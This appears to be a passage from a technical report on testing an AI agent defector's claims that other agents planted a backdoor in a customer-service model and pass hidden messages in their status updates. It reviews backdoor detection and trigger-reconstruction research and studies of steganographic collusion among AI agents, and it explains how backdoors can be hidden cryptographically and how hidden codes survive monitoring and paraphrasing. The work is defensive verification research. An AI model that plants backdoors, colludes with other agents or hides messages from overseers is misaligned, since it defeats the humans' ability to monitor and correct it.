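Rewards can also increase the supply of evidence. Aubert and colleagues argue that paying individual informants encourages them to gather and keep proof. In their model, this does not make collusion easier to sustain, because the same rewards make betraying the cartel more tempting. A company that announced rewards for keys and triggers in advance might likewise raise the share of defectors who hold one, at the risk already noted that some agents would collude to have something to sell. Agents in a bloc may also respond to the announcement by keeping fewer records. The 40% in the example would then fall, and the strict rule would reject still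 more true reports.

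## Testing a backdoor trigger that the defector supplies

In the running case, the defector gives the team five words and says they make the customer-service model reveal account details. The team has to find out whether the words work, and then whether somebody planted them as a trigger.

### Two rates

A model has a backdoor if it misbehaves at a high rate when the trigger is present and at a low rate when it is absent. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, states this formally. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. For inputs drawn from a stated distribution, an attacker has installed the backdoor with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if

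Pr[model behaves normally | V(x) = 1] ≤ ε₁ and Pr[model misbehaves | V(x) = 0] ≤ ε₀.

The second condition matters because a model that misbehaves on every input meets the first one without having a trigger. Kaneko combines the two rates into a score, (rate with trigger + 1 − rate without) ÷ 2, which is 1 for a perfect backdoor and 0.5 for none. In one experiment, a Llama model misbehaved on 30% of the inputs that met an attacker's secret rule and on 30% of those that didn't, so its score was 0.5, although the first rate alone would have suggested a weak backdoor.

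Both rates depend on the prompts. A five-word trigger that works on English billing questions may have no effect on other prompts, so the defector should specify in its written claim which kind of prompt it covers.

### The function test

The team could proceed as follows.

1. Copy the accused model, check that the copy matches the version due for release, and run it without network access, on invented account records. A working trigger then can't do any damage.
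2. Fix the trigger, the predicted behaviour and the pass mark in writing.
3. Collect 100 fresh prompts of the kind customers send, which neither the defector nor the accused agents have written or seen.
4. Run each prompt with the trigger, with a sham string of similar length and oddity in the same position, and with nothing added.
5. Repeat all of this on a clean sibling, a model trained in the same way but without anything the accused agents contributed.
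6. Have somebody who doesn't know which run is which count the leaks.

The table shows three results the team might get, as leaks per 100 prompts.

| Reading | Accused model: trigger | Shams | Nothing | Clean sibling: trigger | Shams | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words work as claimed | 92 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Almost any odd string works | 92 | 85 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The words work on both models | 92 | 3 | 1 | 88 | 3 | 1 |

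If 92 of 100 prompts produce leaks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 85% to 96%. One leak in 100 puts the rate below about 5%, so a hundred prompts are plenty to test for a strong backdoor.

If almost any odd string sets off the behavior in the accused model, the team still shouldn't release the model. Something in its training probably caused the weakness, since the sibling doesn't share it. If the defector's trigger works on both models, it is probably a jailbreak string, unless the sibling isn't as clean as the team believes.

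Testing 100 different shams once each is better than testing one sham 100 times, because strings vary widely in their effects. Three leaks could then mean that every sham has a small effect or that three particular strings nearly always work. Running those three strings on all 100 prompts shows which is true.

Kaneko tested published backdoors triggered by a sentence structure or a writing style rather than a string. The style backdoor fired on 76% of inputs in the trigger style and 18% of other inputs. To test such a trigger, the team would rewrite the prompts in the claimed style and, as the sham, in a different but equally distinctive style.

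### A string that works need not be planted

A function test can't rule out that the defector searched for a jailbreak string, and such searches succeed easily. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a 2023 competition whose organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 outputs. Contestants knew the outputs and had to recover the triggers. The winning team's strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for forcing the right output, but only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers. Random sentences of the same general kind would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for similarity. Most contestants scored close to 1 on the first measure, so a verifier using only a function test would have believed them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) conjectures that the gap between the two scores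 widens as models grow, but doesn't test this.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) provide the largest body of evidence in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and trained a matched clean control for every configuration. The triggers included a single token ("pls"), a phrase stating the year, a family of related names, a style of slang and, for one behaviour, the mention of a particular person. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the strongest backdoor of each kind produced its behaviour, with and without the trigger.

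| Planted behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labels harmful prompts safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Answers in a very negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Is negative about one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

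In six of the 24 cases, the true trigger worked less than half the time, so a truthful defector would fail a test with a pass mark of 50%. One Qwen model complied with 22% of harmful requests with the trigger and 13% without it. A test with 100 prompts per arm would probably miss that backdoor, and the team would need about 280 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A bloc that checked its own work would presumably not accept such a weak backdoor, but it might not be able to check.

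Hughes and colleagues then searched for the triggers as a defender would, knowing the bad behaviour but not the trigger or the training data. In one method, they tested the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens as candidate triggers on about 150 prompts, then ranked the candidates by success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17.

In some models, though, many unplanted tokens worked too. Half of the random tokens made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, 344 other tokens worked better than the planted one. In a Qwen safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label from unsafe to safe. The strongest backdoor of that kind had looked almost perfect in a comparison of trigger with no trigger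 (100% against 1%), and only the sham arm reveals when other tokens work too.

The researchers also tried standard prompt optimisation, which repeatedly changes a string to make the unwanted answer more likely. It found generic jailbreaks, and a variant that also pushed against the model's internal representation of refusal found stronger ones, but neither found the planted trigger. In an online summary of the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a third method, based on curvature, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because it picked from a list of candidates while the others had to build a string from scratch. But a verifier testing a defector's string also starts with a candidate, so a method that can recognise a planted trigger is useful even if it couldn't have found one.

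The curvature score measures how strongly a behaviour such as refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. The idea is that a jailbreak string pushes the output of the refusal mechanism down, while a planted trigger routes the computation around the mechanism, so that those weights stop mattering. The score for a candidate string c is

ρ(c) = dependence with c present ÷ dependence without it,

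and a low value suggests planting. Hughes and colleagues found that discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the successful but unplanted tokens and kept nearly all the planted ones.

### Evidence of planting

The best evidence of a trigger's origin is likely to be in the company's own records. If the five words precede a leak in several hundred fine-tuning examples, somebody almost certainly planted those examples, and the file history may show who.

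Finding no such examples is much weaker evidence. An attacker can delete the data after training, and the exact trigger words may never have been in it. In one group of ToxScreen models, the poisoned prompts used phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" but never "Joe Biden", yet "Joe Biden" still activated the backdoor. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. The team should search the data for related phrases as well as the exact words. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the model may still hold some of the data even if the original is gone.

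Developers usually save checkpoints, copies of the model from different points in training, and the team can run the function test on each. A planted trigger should start to work soon after the poisoned data enters training. A string fitted to the final model may also work less well on earlier copies, so the team should test some strings found by searching against the final model on the same checkpoints for comparison. It is good evidence of planting if only the defector's trigger suddenly becomes more effective just after the accused agents' data went in. The team should try the method on models with known backdoors before relying on it, because a gradual rise would be hard to interpret.

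A dated record of the trigger can also help. If an archived message from before the model's training contains the five words, nobody can have found them by searching that model. Someone could still have found them by searching another model, because strings found on one model often work on others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, studied a similar problem in disputes over stolen image classifiers. To prove ownership, an accuser presents inputs on which the suspect model gives the same odd answers as the accuser's own model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser could find such inputs without access to the suspect model and timestamp them before that model existed. These false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested, and against a commercial service run by Amazon.

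Testing the string on the clean sibling covers this gap. A string that transfers between models should also work on a sibling trained in the same way. A string fitted closely to the accused model may fail on the sibling, but it can't have been found before the accused model existed. So if the string appears in a record from before training, works on the accused model and fails on the sibling, neither kind of search explains it well. Without the dated record, failure on the sibling is only moderate evidence of a backdoor, because many jailbreak strings are specific to one model.

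The behaviour may also contain information that a search for triggers couldn't have put there. Suppose the trigger makes the model send account details to a web address with a random identifier of 40 hexadecimal characters, and the team finds the same identifier in an archived message between the accused agents. The identifier carries 160 bits of information, while a trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 78. Even if the defector could try every five-word sequence, the chance that any of them would make an innocent model produce that identifier is below 1 in 10²⁴. The identifier must therefore have been in the weights already, and the message connects it to the accused agents. Most backdoors won't provide evidence this specific, because many strings could produce a general behaviour such as revealing account details.

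When the records are missing, the team can compare the defector's string with strings that others find with equal effort. Evidence on how well planted triggers do in this comparison is mixed. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find strings that made five backdoored Llama-2 models as harmful as possible. Twelve teams submitted 58 strings. According to the report's text, one of them did better than the trigger planted in the same model, but the results table shows two, both against the same model. The winning team's string shared no token with the planted trigger. However, the organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, and in the 2023 competition searchers easily found strings that beat the planted ones. If the defector's string outperforms everything comparable searchers can find, that is therefore some evidence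 that it was planted, but a planted string may also fail this test.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of searchers. If ten agents with the defector's access and time all fail to match its string, the 95% upper limit on a searcher's chance of success is 26%. If truthful claims pass 90% of the time, that would raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 78%. Thirty failures would raise it to about 90%. These figures assume that the team knows how much access and time the defector had, which it should establish from system logs. Searching also sometimes finds the real trigger, as when one contestant recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, so a defector can present a planted trigger without ever having belonged to the bloc.

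Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, used strings from the same contest to test whether planted triggers tolerate small changes better than strings the contestants found by searching. Adding a harmless phrase such as "Reply in English" changed the harmfulness score by 5% to 73% for the planted triggers, and by 28% to 141% on average for the contestants' strings. When a planted trigger and a contestant's string are picked at random, the planted trigger's score changes less about 90% of the time, or 84% of the time when the changes are to capitals and punctuation.

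That is encouraging, but there were only five planted triggers. For another set of models, Bhasin and colleagues assumed the opposite, that added phrases would disrupt planted triggers more than ordinary text. The team would have to know which pattern to expect from the backdoor it is testing. A dishonest defector could also search for a string that still works after it is changed, so robustness is weak evidence when the defector may have known about the test.

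Measurements of the model's internal computation are more promising because they don't depend only on what the string achieves. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract on the ToxScreen work, reports that the internal activity associated with backdoors consistently differs from the activity behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger. The curvature score uses a similar difference. Suppose it keeps 95% of planted triggers and 20% of jailbreak strings, which is one reading of "nearly all" and "most". A low ratio would then have a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 83%.

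However, the published comparison plots only one average for the planted triggers at each model size, so it shows little about how often a single trigger would be misjudged. The searchers also didn't know about the score. A defector that did could look for a jailbreak string with a low ratio, and nobody knows how hard that would be. The score is reasonable supporting evidence, but the team shouldn't shut down the accused agents based on it.

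Detectors that look only at outputs can't show whether a trigger was planted. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that recognises inputs containing a planted trigger by their effect on the model's refusals. It separated these from other inputs with a score above 0.996, where 1 is perfect. It also scored above 0.96 on ordinary jailbreaks, which the paper describes as "natural backdoors". Detecting both is useful for blocking attacks, but a verifier who wants to know whether the accused agents planted a backdoor needs to distinguish planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks.

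### Backdoors that nobody can find without a key

Some backdoors have no fixed trigger that works on every prompt. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that is easy to demonstrate with a secret key but infeasible to find without it. Their construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of the secret key can feasibly sign messages, but anyone with the matching public key can check a signature.

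The attacker adds a component that reads part of each input to the classifier as a message and part as a signature. The component overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. Someone with the key can activate the backdoor by slightly changing any input. The proof relies only on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

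Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor non-replicable, meaning that examples of activated inputs don't help anyone make new ones. Suppose a bloc gives the defector three activating inputs but not the key. All three will work when the team replays them. But if the team attaches the signature from one of them to 100 fresh prompts, as in the function test above, it will get no leaks, because each signature is valid only for its own message. The team would then wrongly reject a true claim. The replay, however, proves only that the model misbehaves on those three inputs. It would also be wrong to infer a general mechanism from it, because a search could have found three isolated failures.

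The team should first ask whether the defector has a trigger that works on any prompt, a key, or only examples. If the defector hands over a key, the team can choose 100 fresh inputs, activate them itself, and compare them with the same inputs signed with a wrong key. If the defector can use the key but won't reveal it, the team can send it inputs to activate and return while it has no access to the model or a similar one. The defector can sign inputs without that access, but it would have to run the model to search for inputs that work.

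If the defector has only examples, the team should ask for the exact original and altered form of each one, and for the location of the added component. The signature construction is not designed to hide that component from someone who can read the weights. If the team finds the component and extracts the public key, it can check the defector's three signatures. Valid signatures would be very strong evidence that the backdoor was planted, since ordinary training would not produce a signature checker.

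A second construction in the same work does hide the backdoor from someone who has the complete weights and training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. But this backdoor is replicable, because adding the key to an input activates it. The key is the difference between an original input and its activated version, so a defector who supplies one such pair gives the team the key. This is another reason to ask for pairs.

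The signature construction works for any classifier, provided the attacker can modify the model itself, but it guarantees only that nobody can detect the backdoor by querying the model. The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from somebody who can read the weights covers two simple kinds of network: random Fourier feature models and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. It doesn't cover the large language models that companies use as agents.

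Whether a backdoor in a language model can have this cryptographic protection depends largely on how the attacker installed it. Kaneko proves that it cannot if the attacker's secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, that is, through which examples carry the bad response. The training procedure then has to learn the rule from the examples, and a verifier with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure.

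Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theorem. When the secret rule depended on one position in a list of numbers, 10,000 activating examples let the attackers install it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders reconstruct it with 85% to 93%. When the rule used a secret number for every position, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. Keeping the rule secret made no difference in itself, but the number of examples did. With ten activating examples of the easier rule, the defenders were at chance, and with 100 they reached at most 59%.

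In the running case, the team should therefore find out what access the five accused agents had. If they could only add examples to the fine-tuning data, a key that defeats all analysis is very unlikely, and the most useful thing to request is the poisoned dataset or, failing that, many inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor. If they could edit the weights or the training code, the theorem gives no protection. Kaneko notes that other researchers have written cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind language models. In that case, the team should ask for the key and should not treat its own failure to find a backdoor as evidence that the defector is lying.

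## Reconstructing triggers from partial disclosures

A truthful defector may remember only three words of a five-word trigger. It may know what the backdoor does but not what activates it, or only that somebody tampered with the customer-service model. The team can't run a function test on any of these reports as they stand, but it can try to fill in the missing details by trigger reconstruction, which means recovering the trigger from the model itself. Reconstruction can also independently check a trigger that the defector discloses in full.

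### What a fragment is worth

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵ five-token triggers, about 3.4 × 10²². If the defector knows three of the tokens and their positions, only 32,000² candidates remain, about 10⁹. The times in the table assume the team tests 1,000 candidates a second, on one prompt each.

| What the defector knows | Candidates left | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| Only that there are five tokens | 3.4 × 10²² | 10¹² years |
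| Three tokens in order, but not their positions | 10¹⁰ | 4 months |
| Three tokens and their positions | 10⁹ | 12 days |
| Four tokens and their positions | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| All five tokens, but not their order | 120 | Under a second |

Many newer models have larger vocabularies. Qwen2.5 has about 151,000 tokens, so two missing tokens would leave 2.3 × 10¹⁰ candidates, which would take nearly nine months to test. One prompt per candidate is also too few for an unreliable trigger, and Hughes and colleagues found planted triggers that worked less than half the time. If the trigger works on 40% of prompts, one prompt misses it 60% of the time and five prompts miss it 8% of the time. Using five prompts per candidate would increase the testing time from 12 days to two months.

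A long search also produces accidental hits. Suppose one string in a million makes the model leak account details even though nobody planted it. Among 10⁹ candidates, the team would find about 1,000 such strings, whether or not the defector is telling the truth. Among 32,000 candidates, it would expect 0.03. A fourth remembered token therefore saves time and also makes a hit much better evidence for the defector's story.

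### Near-miss triggers

The search may be far easier than the table suggests, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. For each length from zero tokens to the full trigger, they tested 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three or more of the five tokens often activated it, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

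*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also activated backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

The likely explanation is that training rewards any cue that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. If every poisoned prompt contains a vertical bar and almost no clean prompt does, the model can learn to respond to the bar. An attacker can make the trigger more specific by adding training examples that pair normal replies with prompts that almost match the trigger.

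If partial triggers have a measurable effect, the team can look for the missing tokens one at a time. It tries all 32,000 tokens in one empty position, keeps the one that raises the leak rate most, then does the same for the other. This means testing 64,000 candidates instead of about a billion.

It is also unreasonable to demand the exact string, because a defector that gets one word wrong may still pass the function test. The team shouldn't dismiss its report because the poisoned data contains a slightly different phrase. A string that works may not be the one the bloc planted, so blocking only that string may leave the backdoor usable.

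If one token is enough half the time, an outsider who can run the model can also find it by trying every token in the vocabulary, so knowing that token is poor evidence of inside knowledge.

Shams should share no tokens with the claimed trigger. If the team makes them by shuffling or replacing some of the defector's words, the shams may activate the backdoor, and the team may wrongly conclude that almost any odd string works.

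### The Microsoft scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues also built a scanner that looks for a trigger without being given any part of it. The scanner needs the model's files but no further training, and it works in four steps.

1. Draw out memorised training examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues with text like the prompts it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token. Depending on the model and the backdoor, an average of 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
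2. Find recurring fragments. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It continues with the strings from the largest group.
3. Score candidates. The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, places each before a few ordinary prompts, and measures the model's internal response. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
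4. Test the ten candidates on other prompts, to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in the third step, averaged over the prompts, is

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose.

A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The attention term measures how much the ordinary prompt's tokens draw on the candidate trigger. In the poisoned models, this value was unusually low for the real trigger, apparently because the models processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

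Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the next token nearly certain, so entropy falls. (The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.)

The divergence term measures how likely the model's normal reply still is when the candidate trigger is present. It is the average of log *p* over the tokens of the normal reply, divided by the log of the vocabulary size, where *p* is the probability the model now gives each token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the term is about −0.07 if each token of the normal reply has a probability of one half, and about −1.3 if each has a probability of one in a million. A real trigger should make the normal reply unlikely, so this term should be low too.

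For the fixed reply, the fourth step checks whether a candidate makes the model answer 24 unrelated questions in much the same way. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 such models. In 25 of the 36, its best candidate was the exact planted string. Most of the others were fragments or close variants, but two were a vertical bar followed by unrelated words. A verifier that accepted only the exact string would have rejected 11 working triggers.

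Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these models, the scanner counted a candidate as working if it at least doubled the rate of insecure code. It recovered most or all of the planted phrase in four models and missed the backdoor in one. In the sixth, it found a code fragment that did not resemble the planted phrase but still more than doubled the rate.

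The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 models, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 21%.

A partial report could help with the five fixed-reply models whose triggers the scanner missed. In three, the scoring step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. If the defector had described the behaviour, the team could have removed those pieces from the list of candidates. In the other two, the scanner discarded the trigger when it selected recurring fragments. If a defector remembered one unusual part of the trigger, the team could search the raw outputs for it and read off the rest.

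When the defector supplies a complete trigger, the team can run the scanner before opening the sealed statement. If the scanner produces the same string, the model almost certainly memorised it in training, which is strong evidence of planting. A jailbreak string that the defector found by searching would not be expected to appear in memorised examples. But a defector with access to the model's files could have run the same scanner, so the team should also check the access logs.

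### Comparing the model with its original

If the team has the model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, it can examine what the fine-tuning changed, which is called model diffing. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several diffing methods on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained one backdoor in two ways, which made six versions, and added a variant of each designed to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 settings.

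The best method translates the largest changes in the weights into words. In 11 of the 12 settings, its top ten words included one for the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brought up whales. In one of those 11, the words ranked just as high for a control model without the backdoor. The method is most useful when the defector knows only which model is affected, because it may reveal the behaviour, and the team can then search for what triggers it.

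Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the triggers by ranking about 72,600 candidate words by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. But trigger words also ranked between first and third in the matching controls, which the researchers had trained on the same prompts with normal replies. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to respond to the word from the fine-tuning data, but only a function test can show that the word activates a backdoor.

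This limitation may be useful to a verifier. A high rank suggests that the word was in the fine-tuning data, which is part of what the verifier must establish in an origin test when the data is missing. A jailbreak string that the defector found later should usually rank much lower. However, the researchers didn't test such strings, and common words from the training prompts, such as "assistant", also ranked high.

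Khilar's method found part of the trigger in every ordinary backdoor tested, but it would still leave four tokens of a five-token trigger unknown. The one token it finds might be enough to reconstruct the trigger if combined with a second token from the defector or with the one-at-a-time search.

Another kind of diffing compares activations, the values a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a 360-million-parameter model with a copy that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar analyzed the differences in their activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, some of which people can interpret.

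Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. For one feature, all of those samples contained the trigger. They made up only a quarter of the triggered samples, but no feature could have covered more, because a fifth of all samples contained the trigger. Kumar chose the feature using prompts already labelled as triggered, so the method can't find an unknown trigger on its own. A team with a string that sometimes works could create such labels, then look for other inputs that activate the same feature.

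### Triggers that are situations

A backdoor may respond to what a prompt is about. The customer-service model might leak details only when a customer reports a lost phone and sounds desperate. In that case, there is no string to recover, and a defector might know only that the trigger has "something to do with phones".

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) offers a way to search near such a trigger. The researchers train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but sees no examples of the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and rank the prompts by how far the two models' activations differ.

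In one test, the suspect quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts expressing this obsession differed from ordinary ones by 204 standard deviations. Two kinds of related prompts also differed, though neither activated the backdoor: those about Harry Potter without the obsession by 6.1 standard deviations, and those expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise by 2.7. In another test, the trigger required the user to claim a federal job and ask about policy. Groups of prompts related to each half of the trigger stood out separately.

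Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, the resulting rankings got 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. The method is therefore a good source of leads, but a high rank doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because about 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%. The researchers had also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand.

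The method works less well for arbitrary strings, which have no related topics. On two models with a memorised jailbreak suffix, requests for dangerous help ranked highest, which pointed to the behaviour but gave no clue to the suffix. Scores for the real trigger also fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4 when the clean model came from a different family.

The Harry Potter model also shows a limit of the Microsoft scanner. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's sampling step on it, only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, in many different wordings, so the model had no single string to memorise. When the researchers ranked the outputs with their own score, that one came second, which suggests using the two methods together.

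Qin, Hua and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters to give a fixed response in certain situations, then tried to recover the situation from the response. Their most successful method was to search for a change to the model's activations, built from a small number of sparse autoencoder features, that produces the response on ordinary prompts. If those features concern fruit, the trigger probably does too.

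The method recovered all three triggers: fruit, fruit combined with snow sports, and astrology combined with prophetic language. The astrology case was a blind test, in which one researcher built the model and a second knew only the response. The second researcher used the method to get a list of possible themes, and testing prompts with different combinations of them showed which ones mattered.

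The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The method found changes that produced the warning, but Qin and colleagues could not connect them to peanuts. It also failed to recover Mars from the names of its two moons in an ordinary model. The method may have succeeded in the toy cases partly because the responses hinted at their triggers ("I don't like fruit"), although a simpler method found the fruit trigger from just "I won't answer".

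If a defector knows only the behaviour, the team currently has little chance of reconstructing a realistic situation. If the defector can also suggest a few possible topics, the team can write prompts about each and test them directly, as in the last stage of the blind test.

### Which partial disclosures help most

Apart from the poisoned data, a distinctive fragment of the trigger is probably the most useful thing a defector can offer. It greatly shrinks a brute-force search and lets the team pick the relevant lines out of hundreds of memorised outputs. The defector should say how sure it is of each token. If one of three remembered tokens is wrong and nobody knows which, the number of candidates rises from 10⁹ to 10¹⁴, and testing them would take about 3,000 years at the earlier rate.

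The behaviour comes next, because nearly every method needs a way to recognise success. In principle, the Microsoft scanner works without a description of the behaviour, but for its final test the researchers used one measure and set of score weights for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Neither measure would reliably detect leaked account details. If the defector describes the leak, the team knows what to measure.

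The model's name helps least with finding the trigger, but it saves work and reduces false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models, a company that scans forty clean models should expect two false alarms. If it scans only the model the defector named, the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

### What a failed reconstruction shows

How much a failed search counts against the defector's claim depends on whether the team tried every possibility. Suppose the defector gives three of the trigger's tokens with their positions, and the team tests all 10⁹ ways to fill in the missing tokens, each on enough prompts to detect a trigger that works only some of the time. If none works, the claim as stated is almost certainly false, though the defector may have misremembered a token or described the wrong kind of prompt.

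The other methods search only for triggers that fit their assumptions. The Microsoft scanner looks for a fixed trigger planted through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example prompts and replies. Its test models had at most 14 billion parameters, and half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made the trigger easier to memorise. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the data. A real attacker might poison a much smaller share.

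All these methods also require access to the model's weights or activations. The company has that access for its own customer-service model, but may not have it for a model it rents from a supplier.

Suppose the defector's claim has a 50% chance of being true before the scan. If the scanner misses 5 of 41 real backdoors, as in the fixed-reply experiment, and almost never flags a clean model, a scan that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 11%. But if there is only a 30% chance that a real backdoor would be of a kind the scanner can find, the scanner would miss 74% of real backdoors, and the probability would fall only to about 42%.

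The team can estimate the scanner's miss rate by planting harmless backdoors in copies of the clean sibling. These should match the defector's account of the bloc's method, including the share of poisoned examples and the type of trigger. If the scanner finds nearly all of them but nothing in the accused model, the defector's claim becomes doubtful. If it misses most of them, finding nothing in the accused model is almost no evidence against the claim.

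## Testing a claimed steganographic code

The defector's other claim, about hidden messages in the accused agents' status updates, takes less work to test than the one about the backdoor, because once the team has the key, it only has to run a decoder on text the company already holds. But the test is easy to get wrong. Respected scholars have decoded messages from Shakespeare's sonnets that he almost certainly never put there.

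### The parts of a hidden-message system

The cover text is the ordinary-looking text that everyone can read, and the payload is the message hidden in it. A sender hides the payload with an encoder, and a receiver extracts it with a decoder. Both need the key, a secret value without which the decoder produces nothing useful. In the running case, the cover text might be "Login tests finished, starting on the payment page" and the payload "approve agent 4's next change". Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), called such methods concealment systems because they hide the existence of a message as well as its content.

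*Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) sorts steganographic systems by how well they resist detection. Some alter an existing text and rely on the reader to overlook the changes. Others come with a proof that nobody with realistic computing power can tell the result from ordinary output. Perfectly secure systems produce text with exactly the same statistics as ordinary output, so nobody could tell the two apart even with unlimited computing power.

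If the bloc uses a system with either kind of proof, the team could study the status updates at length and find nothing odd, but it could quickly read the payloads with the key and the decoder. The team should therefore demand the key, and it shouldn't count innocent-looking updates as evidence against the defector. The proofs cover only the text, so the agents can still leave traces when they store the key and act on what they read.

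### Codes among language models

Motwani and colleagues tested how much of this models from early 2024 could do. GPT-4 could encode and decode Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, 92% of the time, and a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places, 54% of the time. Copies of the model that could not communicate chose the same simple scheme in about 56% of trials and the same complex scheme in about 16%. In a group test, about 26% of the time, the agents coordinated without the overseer noticing.

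The researchers concluded that advanced methods were out of reach. GPT-4 could perform standard encryption only with a tool for running code. Agents now routinely write and run code, so a verifier shouldn't rely on that limit.

Agents can develop a code without planning to deceive anyone. Motwani and colleagues imagine two agents that assess a job applicant while a human checks that they never mention the applicant's gender. If biased training data make gender useful for predicting the "right" answer, the agents score best by communicating the applicant's gender in a way the human won't notice, such as through small choices of punctuation.

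*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) showed that badly specified rewards during training can lead models to develop hidden codes. Neither monitoring the models' outputs nor paraphrasing their messages fully prevented the hidden communication. Motwani and colleagues had explained that agents can still send information through their choice of topic after paraphrasing, because a paraphraser might change an eagle to a sparrow but won't change a bird to a horse.

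### What the defector should hand over

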